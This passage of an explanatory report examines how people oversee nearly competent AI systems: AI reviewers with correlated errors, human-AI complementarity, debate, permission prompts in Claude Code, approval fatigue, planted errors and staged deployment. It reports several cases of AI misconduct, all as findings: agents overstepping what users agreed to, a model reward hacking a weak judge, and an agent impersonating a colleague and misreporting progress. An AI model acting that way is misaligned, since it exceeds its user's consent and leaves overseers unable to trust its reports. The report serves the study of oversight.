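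The list of assumptions seems more promising than the ticks, because it shows the user what she forgot to specify. Participants praised it, and a few used it to find errors. If an agent writes "I assumed that you don't live in Washington State", a resident can correct the answer in seconds, even if she would never have thought to mention where she lives. But the agent can only list assumptions it is aware of making, and two participants worried that a short or empty list meant missing details.

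Users can't write down all their requirements in advance. Some participants changed their minds about what they wanted after seeing partial results, and one noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes but decided that five was enough. A test for completeness would have rejected the result that this user accepted.

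## Using AI to help people find AI errors

When no test can show whether a piece of work is correct, an overseer can use a second AI system to look for errors or to help her look. This helps only if the second system finds errors that she would miss. Researchers use the term complementarity when a person and an AI system make different mistakes, so that together they could do better than either alone. For example, a lawyer who spots bad clauses but skims over dates complements a program that catches wrong dates but misses bad clauses.

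### When a second reviewer helps

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of a system's errors, and someone fixes every error that either of them flags. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 30% of 30%, or 9%. But some errors are hard for everyone, so a reviewer is more likely to miss an error that her colleague has also missed. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this. If the reviewers' miss rates are m₁ and m₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share of errors that both miss is

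m₁m₂ + ρ × √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

For a system that is wrong 3% of the time, this gives:

| Reviewers, each missing 30% | Errors that everyone misses | Escaped errors per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 9.0 |
| Two, unrelated misses | 9% | 2.7 |
| Two, correlation of 0.5 | 19.5% | 5.9 |
| Two, identical misses | 30% | 9.0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer stops about three errors per thousand outputs instead of six.

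Choosing an AI reviewer from a different developer may do little to reduce the errors it shares with the model it reviews. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same claims, using 15 open-weight models from five families. When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 versus 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs (8.9% versus 9.8%), and with another way of reading the verdicts it was slightly higher. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Much of the overlap comes from each model's own error rate, so the second model's accuracy probably matters more to an overseer than who made it.

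Adding more AI reviewers quickly stops helping because their errors are correlated. If n reviewers have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts nine AI judges at 2.2 votes by this measure. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges with a correlation of 0.36 were worth about 2.6 votes. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth less than 2.8 votes, because the formula's value can't exceed 1/ρ.

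*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports more similar errors among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. These results suggest that as models improve, one nearly competent system is more likely to miss another's errors, which is a reason to consider human checkers instead.

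### People and AI on the same questions

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared people and AI on 3,957 items from eight datasets. One dataset asked whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it, another whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, and others tested facts or reasoning. The researchers recruited 416 people online. Three people answered each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. The committees were right 62.5% of the time and the AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 65.3% of the time, but often on different items:

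| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew whether to believe the committee or the AI would be right 78.0% of the time, almost 13 percentage points more than the AI alone. Both were wrong on 22% of items, compared with the 13% expected if their mistakes had been unrelated. But people's errors were less correlated with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's were with those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash (0.60). On seven of the eight datasets, the committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall.

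Nobody has that ideal chooser. Shi and colleagues tried several rules for picking between the two answers, mostly based on how confident each side was. Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and kinds of help, the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Rules based on confidence fail when the AI is sure but wrong. On unsafe robot tasks, for example, one rule discarded 39 corrections that people would have made to Sonnet's answers, because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer every time.

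The researchers also gave people AI help before they answered. In one version, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale but no indication of its confidence. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| Kind of help | Committee accuracy overall | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right |
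|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (compared with Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions (compared with Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people with help were right far less often on the items the AI got wrong, which are the only items where a human overseer can improve on the AI.

This pattern would be harder to notice with a better AI. The datasets were deliberately difficult, and Sonnet was wrong on more than a third of the items, so it was far from competent at them. Suppose the candidate answers had the same effects at other error rates, raising people's accuracy by 7.3 points where the AI is right and lowering it by 16.1 points where it is wrong. They would raise overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about 31% of the time. At an error rate of 3%, accuracy would rise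 by almost 7 points, so a manager who tracked only accuracy would consider the help a success, even though people would correct 44% fewer of the AI's errors.

When Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception items, and 16% of the time on items asking which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. They couldn't see which candidate was the favourite, so the rationale for it may have persuaded them. The smaller questions often left people little to do. On a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers.

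In one case, a user had asked about the bad effects of music on hormones, and one of two nearly identical replies ended by asking about a movie the user had seen. All three raters without AI help correctly guessed that the user had preferred that reply. Gemini's comments described the movie as irrelevant or made up, and all three raters who saw them chose the other reply. The movie had presumably come up earlier in the conversation, which neither Gemini nor the raters could see. Gemini's objection was reasonable given the text it had, but it led the raters to the wrong answer.

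Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational. They collected each condition in a separate study, and their records don't show that people were assigned at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. On factual questions, the assistants couldn't search the web, while the AI they were compared with could. The candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on one dataset of factual questions, and some of that drop probably came from worse advice. Corrections fell sharply with both kinds of help, but it is uncertain how much of that fall the help caused.

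One possible cause is that people count the same evidence twice. Suppose an overseer reads a blurry scan of an invoice and is 80% sure that the total is right. An AI reads the same scan and is also 80% sure. If their evidence were independent, and the total was as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, she could now be 94% sure. But they both read the same scan, so she should still be about 80% sure. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who always makes this mistake, as the radiologists in Moehring's study did. If her information overlaps little with the AI's, its advice helps her. With moderate overlap, advice from a strong AI improves her decisions, but advice from a weak one makes them worse. With high overlap, giving her advice is never the best option. It is better to let her decide alone or, once the AI is good enough,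 to let the AI decide.

### Help that points to the source

A study of AI assistance for reviewing court cases had a much better result. When a person is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, nobody on their side points out flaws in the claim, and the court can issue a default judgment against them. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles spend about four minutes checking each case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) found that, in an audit of 188 default judgments the court had granted, 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment altogether, such as a debt too old to sue over.

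One AI assistant checks each legal requirement in a case, recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and quotes the passages it relied on. A program searches the filings for each quotation and drops any it can't find. The user can open the page to read the passage in context. In a randomised experiment, 66 law students had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Those who had it were right 5.3 percentage points more often (a relative gain of 6.0%) and took 25.9% less time per requirement. On one requirement, about the balance of the debt, they made 62% fewer errors.

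Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The reported rates imply that, on the five requirements that some cases failed, students without the assistant caught 67 of 89 defects and raised about 130 false alarms. With it, they caught 75 and raised about 70. The defects were in the debt collectors' filings, so these counts don't directly measure how well students caught the assistant's own mistakes. Worledge and colleagues report that students corrected most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but accepted some in cases that students without it would have got right.

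One reason help worked here and not in the other study is that checking was easy. A student who reads that the last payment was on 4 December 2022 can look up the date in the complaint, but a rationale for preferring one chatbot reply gives her nothing to look up. The assistant helped most with requirements that meant searching many pages for a particular fact. On the chain of ownership of the debt, which takes more reasoning, students caught three of six defects with or without the assistant.

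The assistant was also more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements, by between one and nine points, so students could have improved just by following it. In Shi and colleagues' study, people and AI were about equally accurate, so copying the AI would have helped little. Training may also have mattered, since the law students, unlike the online raters, had practised on real cases.

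The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it compared the assistant only with no assistant, not with the same recommendations without quotations. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people relied on AI more sensibly when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. This supports the idea that evidence helps, although the court assistant did show its verdict. The quotations were also better evidence than the green ticks on the agent's record in the aquarium study, because a program had confirmed that the quoted words were in the file, though not that they were the words that mattered.

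### AI reviewers working alone

If people tend to copy their AI helpers, perhaps the AI should review alone. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93.

Pooling worked well here, which is compatible with the evidence that AI reviewers share blind spots. Seven errors got past all eleven systems in Litvak's ranking. If the systems had missed errors independently, at the rates he reports, there would have been less than a 2% chance of even one error getting past all of them. Running the same model three times found nothing new, so the gain from pooling came from using different systems.

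The pooled result is less impressive for someone who has to read the reviews, because those eleven systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper. Many must have been duplicates, and others may have been about real flaws already in the papers. Litvak didn't measure how many were wrong. The systems that found more planted errors tended to comment more, so some of their advantage may have come from raising more objections.

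All seven errors that no system found were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask whether they had measured things they didn't report, but no system did.

AI judges have the same weakness with clinical notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight AI judge designs on notes drafted from recorded consultations. Each flawed note was paired with a version without the flaw, and the score was how often the judge rated the flawed note lower, so guessing would score 50%. The judges scored between 79% and 94% when the flaw was an added or altered detail, but only between 50% and 63% when it was a missing fact. Asking the judge to look for omissions, changing the wording or taking several votes changed how often it flagged problems but barely helped it tell good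 notes from bad ones.

When a note omits an allergy, the judge has no sentence to check against the transcript, as it would with an added falsehood. The researchers therefore had the AI list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. This caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of good notes. A single prompt with the same steps caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. That is an improvement, but it still misses most omissions and requires a transcript. Making such a list for a psychology paper would require already knowing what the paper should include.

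Physicians may complement AI judges in catching omissions. In the study of AI-drafted messages mentioned earlier, physicians missed most omissions too, but they caught omissions about as often as other errors.

An AI code reviewer can catch nearly every bug and still be of limited use if it also rejects too much correct code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports reviewers that accepted only about 1% of buggy programs but rejected 14% to 16% of correct ones. If a nearly competent system wrote buggy programs 3% of the time, more than four in five of these reviewers' rejections would be mistakes. A programmer who learns this from experience has good reason to start ignoring the rejections.

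The bugs in such tests may also be easier to find than real ones. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments in which an AI reviewer found all five textbook bugs in every run, including a leap-year check that mishandled century years. When recognising a bug required knowledge of the business the code was for, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to interpolate rates. In all five reviews of it, the AI missed this, criticised how the function sorted its data, and declared the code correct.

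AI reviews can draw people's attention to the wrong things. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that conference reviewers and authors valued AI reviews for catching technical mistakes that people had overlooked, but also complained of misreadings, nitpicking and too much text.

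Someone may then have to check the AI reviewer. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct assessments. Even when they disagreed with the AI, they often left their own ratings unchanged. An AI reviewer can also fail because of what people tell it, as Lijo's did when it was given a false error rate.

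### Critics and debate

The idea of using AI to expose AI errors predates these studies. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for different answers while a person judges which is right. They hoped exposing a lie would be easier than defending one, so that a judge could settle questions she couldn't answer alone. An AI critic is a simpler version that reads one answer and tells the judge what is wrong with it.

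In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT to critique code, using examples in which people had planted bugs. For naturally occurring bugs, the company's trainers preferred its critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time, partly because it made fewer petty or invented complaints. OpenAI could make it search more aggressively, but then it reported more problems that didn't exist. According to Shi and colleagues, the critic improved people's reviews, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone. OpenAI now has an AI reviewer read every proposed change to its code, as Trębacz describes in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. About 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive, but Trębacz warns that they may come to rely on it too much.

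Early experiments on debate had mixed results. Debate tended to help when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, since they could quote from it, and to help less when everyone had the same information.

Recent work helps clarify when a critic is useful. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker AI models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings, the judge did clearly better when it heard from a critic as well as the model defending its answer. It accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected about as many right ones. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it.

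Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. A good critic of code gives the judge an input on which the program fails, and the judge can work through it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a similar idea. The AI systems work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can verify, instead of each trying to win.

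Reading a debate sometimes improves people's judgments more than it improves an AI's. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft. The share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. People who instead questioned a single AI adviser told to defend one of the statements didn't improve. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

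This was a real improvement for people, but 57.6% is not much better than chance. The set-up also differed from overseeing a nearly competent system, because one debater always had a false statement to attack. If a system is wrong 3% of the time, a critic that has to object to everything attacks correct work 97% of the time. If it persuades the overseer in just 5% of those cases, she will reject 48 or 49 good outputs per thousand, more than the 30 bad ones she is looking for. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with the answer, which partly avoids this problem.

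Critics may be more valuable while a model is still in training. As the experiments on human approval suggested, a model trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to fool the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. When the model also learned to criticise its own solutions for the judge, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held up. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the model was trained with an answer key.

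The critic could fool the judge too. In early runs, its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also leaves the critic less room to explain a complicated error.

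## Monitoring, spot checks and planted errors

Even with an AI reviewer, the overseer of a busy system can't examine everything closely, so someone has to decide what she looks at and when. Suppose an agent pays 1,000 of a firm's invoices a month and gets 30 wrong.

She could approve each payment before it goes out. This stops a wrong payment if the mistake is visible in the request, such as a transfer to an unknown account. But a second request to pay the same invoice looks normal unless it shows the first payment, and an invoice the agent overlooked never produces a request.

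She could watch the agent work and interrupt it. She might then see it open the same invoice twice, but she has to notice this among everything else on the screen and act before the payment goes through.

She could audit a random sample afterwards. If she picks 50 payments and examines each thoroughly, she will find only one or two of the 30 errors on average, but she will learn roughly how often the agent is wrong, counting errors that nobody suspected. The audit comes too late to stop payments the firm can't recover, and it will almost certainly miss a mistake that happens once in 10,000 payments.

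Or she could review only the payments that a program, or the agent itself, flags as doubtful. She would then spend most of her time on payments with a high chance of being wrong, but she would never see an error that wasn't flagged.

### Errors that nobody flags

Suppose the program flags 100 of the 1,000 payments, and these include 20 of the 30 errors. The overseer reviews the flagged payments and finds 16 of the 20. She can't tell from her results that the other 900 payments contain 10 more errors, because she would have found the same 16 whether they contained none or 200.

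If the flags depend on the system's confidence, flagging more payments helps only a little, because confident errors are among the last that the program would flag. To estimate how many errors go unflagged, the overseer has to audit a random sample of the unflagged payments. If she examines 100 of the 900 and finds one error, her best estimate is nine in total, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to about 46.

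Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows how hard it is to measure the problems that flags miss. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and in auto mode a program decides which of its actions to block. The program blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the program detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

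The true miss rate may be higher than 17%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or something had flagged it afterwards, so the test left out actions that went unnoticed. A random sample would include them, but if one action in a thousand goes too far, someone would have to examine about 52,000 actions to find 52 of them.

### What people do with approval requests

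Outside auto mode, Claude Code asks its user for permission before it runs commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. This doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 1% were dangerous. Distinguishing careful users from careless ones requires knowing which requests are dangerous, so Anthropic planted a dangerous request.

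The company paid 1,053 testers to take part in a session they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

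The testers had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. Those who had seen 50 requests may have been the people who clicked fastest, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic also published the results to justify making auto mode the default. But the testers would have to be very unlike ordinary users for 13.6% to be compatible with careful review.

Users do push back in other situations. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, though often this may be because they want something different rather than because they have spotted an error. Users see a plan once, while they are thinking about what they want. But a plan covers only the agent's intended actions, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

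Many users turn off some or all permission requests. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that people give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience.

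Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, hypothesises that when there are many actions, auditing a sample will catch more errors than approving each one. The hypothesis still needs an experiment, but the arithmetic is plausible. A reviewer who refuses 5% of dangerous requests stops 5 in every 100. If she instead audited a random tenth of the actions and caught 80% of the dangerous ones among them, she would find 8, but only after the agent had acted. Ghanem therefore recommends sampling mainly for actions that the organisation can quickly undo, and keeping individual approval for actions such as changes to login code.

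### Do agents wear down their overseers?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". The person using an agent is usually also its overseer, so each approval request interrupts her work, and she has to judge one step of a process she hasn't followed. Since most steps are fine, she starts to approve without reading, which developers call approval fatigue. She also does less of the task herself and loses practice. If developers then treat her approvals as a sign of good work and train the next version on them, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

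Some parts of this argument have better support than others. The drop from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue. The evidence that experienced people lose skill is mixed, as in the colonoscopy studies, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest the training loop as a possibility but haven't measured it. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding.

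Another explanation for the drop is that people learn from what they see. After 50 harmless requests, a tester has good reason to think that dangerous ones are rare, even if she isn't tired. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotating people between tasks, and grouping related actions into a single review. A break should help a tester who is tired, but one who has concluded that the requests are harmless won't change her mind until she sees a dangerous one.

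Asking overseers how carefully they checked may not reveal the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers work with a coding agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. The programmers knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

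The time they took was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking review times for this reason, and looking for reviewers who get faster while approving as much as before. They also warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less useful once people try to score well on it. For example, reviewers who know they are being timed can leave the page open without reading it.

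### Watching an agent at work

Monitoring runs as they happen could catch many failures early enough to stop them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read the full records of 95 failed runs by six systems of cooperating agents and trace each failure to its source. The typical failure started 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the agents' mistaken belief before the failure, but in 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in only 31% of the runs, and none of the responses fixed it.

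Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the next 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. An overseer would probably have stopped the agent after watching the whole sequence, but might have seen nothing wrong if asked only to approve the message. Wang and colleagues studied only failures, though, so we can't tell how often similar evidence would have raised a false alarm in a run that was going well.

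Most interfaces make such evidence hard to see. Passi and Singh, who did fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society, argue that developers tend to show whatever the system can easily display, such as a scrolling log, instead of what a person needs to notice a failure. The overseer formally in charge may then take the blame for failures she had no real chance to prevent.

The biology laboratory they observed had a better idea of what to check. One task was to label each moment of a fruit fly's leg movement as "on the ground" or "in the air". The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so if the two lines didn't alternate, he could see at a glance that something had gone wrong, without reading any code.

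But even a well-chosen plot doesn't reveal every error. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting the numbering attaches every label to the wrong video frame, yet the code still runs and the plot still looks plausible. The laboratory also examined runs after they had finished, so the fieldwork suggests what to show an overseer but doesn't measure how well people catch errors live.

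### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports have long dealt with the problem that screeners almost never see a weapon. In many countries, software called Threat Image Projection inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports it, the software displays a message that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take more training.

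According to Becker and colleagues, earlier research found that detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with those that hadn't. Screeners also said it made the job more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and the performance data are secret, so outsiders can't check how much the fake images help.

Becker and colleagues tested the idea in the laboratory. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, of which 10% contained a T. Each student did this once with no extra displays and once with 50 extra displays that gave feedback. For about half the students, the extra displays came as a block in the middle, and half of them contained a T. For the rest, the extra displays were scattered throughout and all contained a T, which raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%. Both methods helped students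 find more of the Ts in the original displays, and false alarms remained below 2.2%.

The second experiment shows the main limitation. Students now looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os, and vice versa. The more often a letter appeared among the planted targets, the more the students improved at finding it.

Planted targets can help even if they aren't exact copies of real ones. In an older experiment with images of luggage, planting guns and knives helped people find other guns and knives. But a firm that plants only wrong figures in reports shouldn't expect its reviewers to get better at noticing missing paragraphs. It can also plant omissions, by deleting a paragraph that the report needs.

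In a later experiment with 81 students, planting targets helped even without feedback. The students found 78.9% of real targets of the type planted most often, up from 70.5%. Becker and colleagues conclude that planting works mainly by making people expect more targets. They still recommend feedback, because people missed about 30% of the planted targets, and missed targets can't change what people expect.

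The benefit may fade quickly in more complicated work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern is real, an error planted once a month would do little to keep the reviewer attentive, though it could still help measure the reviewer's attention.

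### Paying people to find planted errors

Planted errors can also give overseers a financial reason to check. Yin and colleagues propose paying overseers a bonus for each planted error they find. The reward for checking then depends on how often the employer plants errors, rather than on q, as it does when overseers are paid for correct outputs.

The overseer in the earlier example can either skip a draft or spend six minutes checking it and catch 70% of errors. If 5% of drafts contain a planted error, checking a draft earns her a bonus 3.5% of the time. A bonus of just under three hours' pay (6/0.035 minutes) is therefore enough to make checking worthwhile. The bonus costs the employer an average of six minutes' pay per draft. These figures are the same whether the system is wrong 3% of the time or 0.01% of the time.

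More generally, Yin and colleagues assume that the overseer chooses how much effort, e, to put into each output. If the employer plants errors in a share ρ of outputs and pays a bonus b for each one she finds, an overseer who cares only about her average pay chooses the effort at which

ρ × b × s′(e) = c′(e)

Here s′(e) is how much her catch rate rises with a little more effort, and c′(e) is how much pay would make up for that extra effort. The left side is what she gains in bonuses, and neither side depends on q. Planting fewer errors works just as well on average if the bonus rises to match, but her income then depends more on luck. If only 1% of drafts contained a planted error, the bonus in the example would have to be more than 14 hours' pay.

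The scheme fails if the reviewer can recognise a planted error without doing the check, because she can then collect the bonuses and ignore everything else. Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make planted errors. The employer can alter correct outputs, which is easy to do many times but may leave signs that reviewers learn to spot. If the output is a number, a small change may be within normal tolerance and a large one may be obvious. Or the employer can reuse mistakes that the system really made and someone corrected. These look exactly like the system's other errors, but the employer needs a supply of them.

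Yin and colleagues tested the scheme as a way to collect labels for statistical estimates. In their experiments, it cost 70% to 80% less than the alternatives for the same precision. They assumed that workers respond to the bonus exactly as the model predicts, so the experiments don't show how real reviewers would behave.

### Estimating the errors that escape

Planted errors also let an employer estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. Suppose the employer adds 50 planted errors to a month's work, and reviewers find 30 of them, along with 12 real errors. Their catch rate on planted errors is 30/50, or 60%. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the 12 they found are 60% of the total, so there were about 12/0.6 = 20 real errors, and they missed about 8.

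This estimate is quite uncertain. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%, which alone puts the number of escaped errors between about 4 and 15. Chance also affects how many of the real errors the reviewers caught. Allowing for both, the 95% interval for escaped errors is about 2 to 19.

More planted errors would narrow this range, but they wouldn't fix the estimate if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Ghanem proposes a measure that captures this problem, the share of a system's own errors that a reviewer misses divided by the share of planted errors that she misses. The estimate is right only if this ratio is 1. In the example, reviewers missed 40% of the planted errors, so other ratios give:

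| Miss rate on real errors ÷ miss rate on planted errors | Catch rate on real errors | Real errors | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 70% | about 17 | about 5 |
| 1 | 60% | 20 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 30 | 18 |
| 2 | 20% | 60 | 48 |

If reviewers miss real errors twice as often as planted ones, 48 errors escaped, rather than the 8 estimated by assuming they miss both at the same rate. The reviewers' results would be the same in either case.

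Large differences of this kind are realistic. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers fixed 75% of the hidden defects in a billing task but only 8% of those in another task. An employer who planted only defects like those in the billing task would greatly overestimate how well reviewers catch the other kind. Planting the system's past mistakes reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because someone had to notice those mistakes first. The errors that nobody has noticed are probably harder to catch, and they are the ones the employer wants to count.

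A random audit can test the estimate. Suppose the reviewers finished 1,000 outputs that month and experts thoroughly re-examine 200 of them. The experts should find one or two errors if 8 escaped the reviewers, and nine or ten if 48 did. An audit this small can't reliably distinguish 8 escaped errors from 18, but it would expose the worst case in the table.

### Planted errors that nobody removes

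In the example, reviewers missed 20 of the 50 planted errors, more than the estimated number of real errors that escaped. If the employer forgets to remove the missed planted errors, the test leaves more errors in the finished work than the system does. Forgetting only a few can still outweigh the benefit of the test. If planting errors raises the catch rate on the 20 real errors from 50% to 60%, reviewers catch two more real errors. Leaving in more than two of the 20 missed planted errors would then make the finished work worse than it would have been without the test.

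Airports avoid this problem because the gun exists only on the screen. Anthropic avoided it by changing only the words that testers saw. A wrong clause planted in a contract or a bug planted in a program is more dangerous, because someone may act on the clause or another agent may build on the bug before anyone removes it. The safest method is to plant the error in a copy and release the original. But if the reviewer also corrects real errors in the copy, someone has to transfer those corrections to the original.

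Planted errors also take up reviewers' time. If the 50 errors come in extra drafts that take five minutes each to review, they add more than four hours of work. Reviewers who come to expect more errors may also reject more correct work, as happened when more of the blood-cell images shown with feedback were cancerous. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, but their study used Ls and Ts, which people rarely confuse.

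Employers also need to be careful about judging individual reviewers by these tests. If ten errors are planted each month, a reviewer who catches 70% on average will catch five or fewer in about one month in seven by chance. Retraining her after each such month would waste her time and probably make her resent the tests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could instead prompt a break or a change of task, which does less harm if the miss was bad luck.

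If the employer tells reviewers about each planted error as soon as they finish reviewing the output, the error is easier to remove and the reviewers get the feedback that Becker and colleagues recommend. But reviewers also learn what planted errors look like, so the employer has to keep making new kinds.

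## Staged deployment

Staged deployment means giving a system wider use or less supervision in steps, each depending on evidence from the one before. An employer who knows roughly how often the system errs, and how many of those errors reviewers miss, can decide how much supervision it still needs. This approach suits nearly competent systems because nobody has to decide at the start whether the system is good enough to work alone.

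### From shadow running to working alone

The agent that pays a firm's 1,000 monthly invoices can first run in what engineers call shadow mode. It prepares each payment but can't send it, and staff pay the invoices as before without seeing its answers. The firm then compares the two sets of payments, and someone has to settle each disagreement, since the staff make mistakes too. Because the staff don't see the agent's answers, shadow mode can't mislead them, but it also can't show how they will behave once they rely on the agent.

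Next, the agent sends payments, but only after a person approves each one. The firm learns whether people and the agent together do better than people did alone. It couldn't have learned this from the shadow results, because people may abandon a correct answer when an AI disagrees, as the physicians in the heart-sound experiment did.

If that goes well, the agent pays invoices without approval, and reviewers examine a random sample afterwards. In the final stage, nobody routinely reviews its payments, though the firm should still follow up on suppliers' complaints and run occasional audits.

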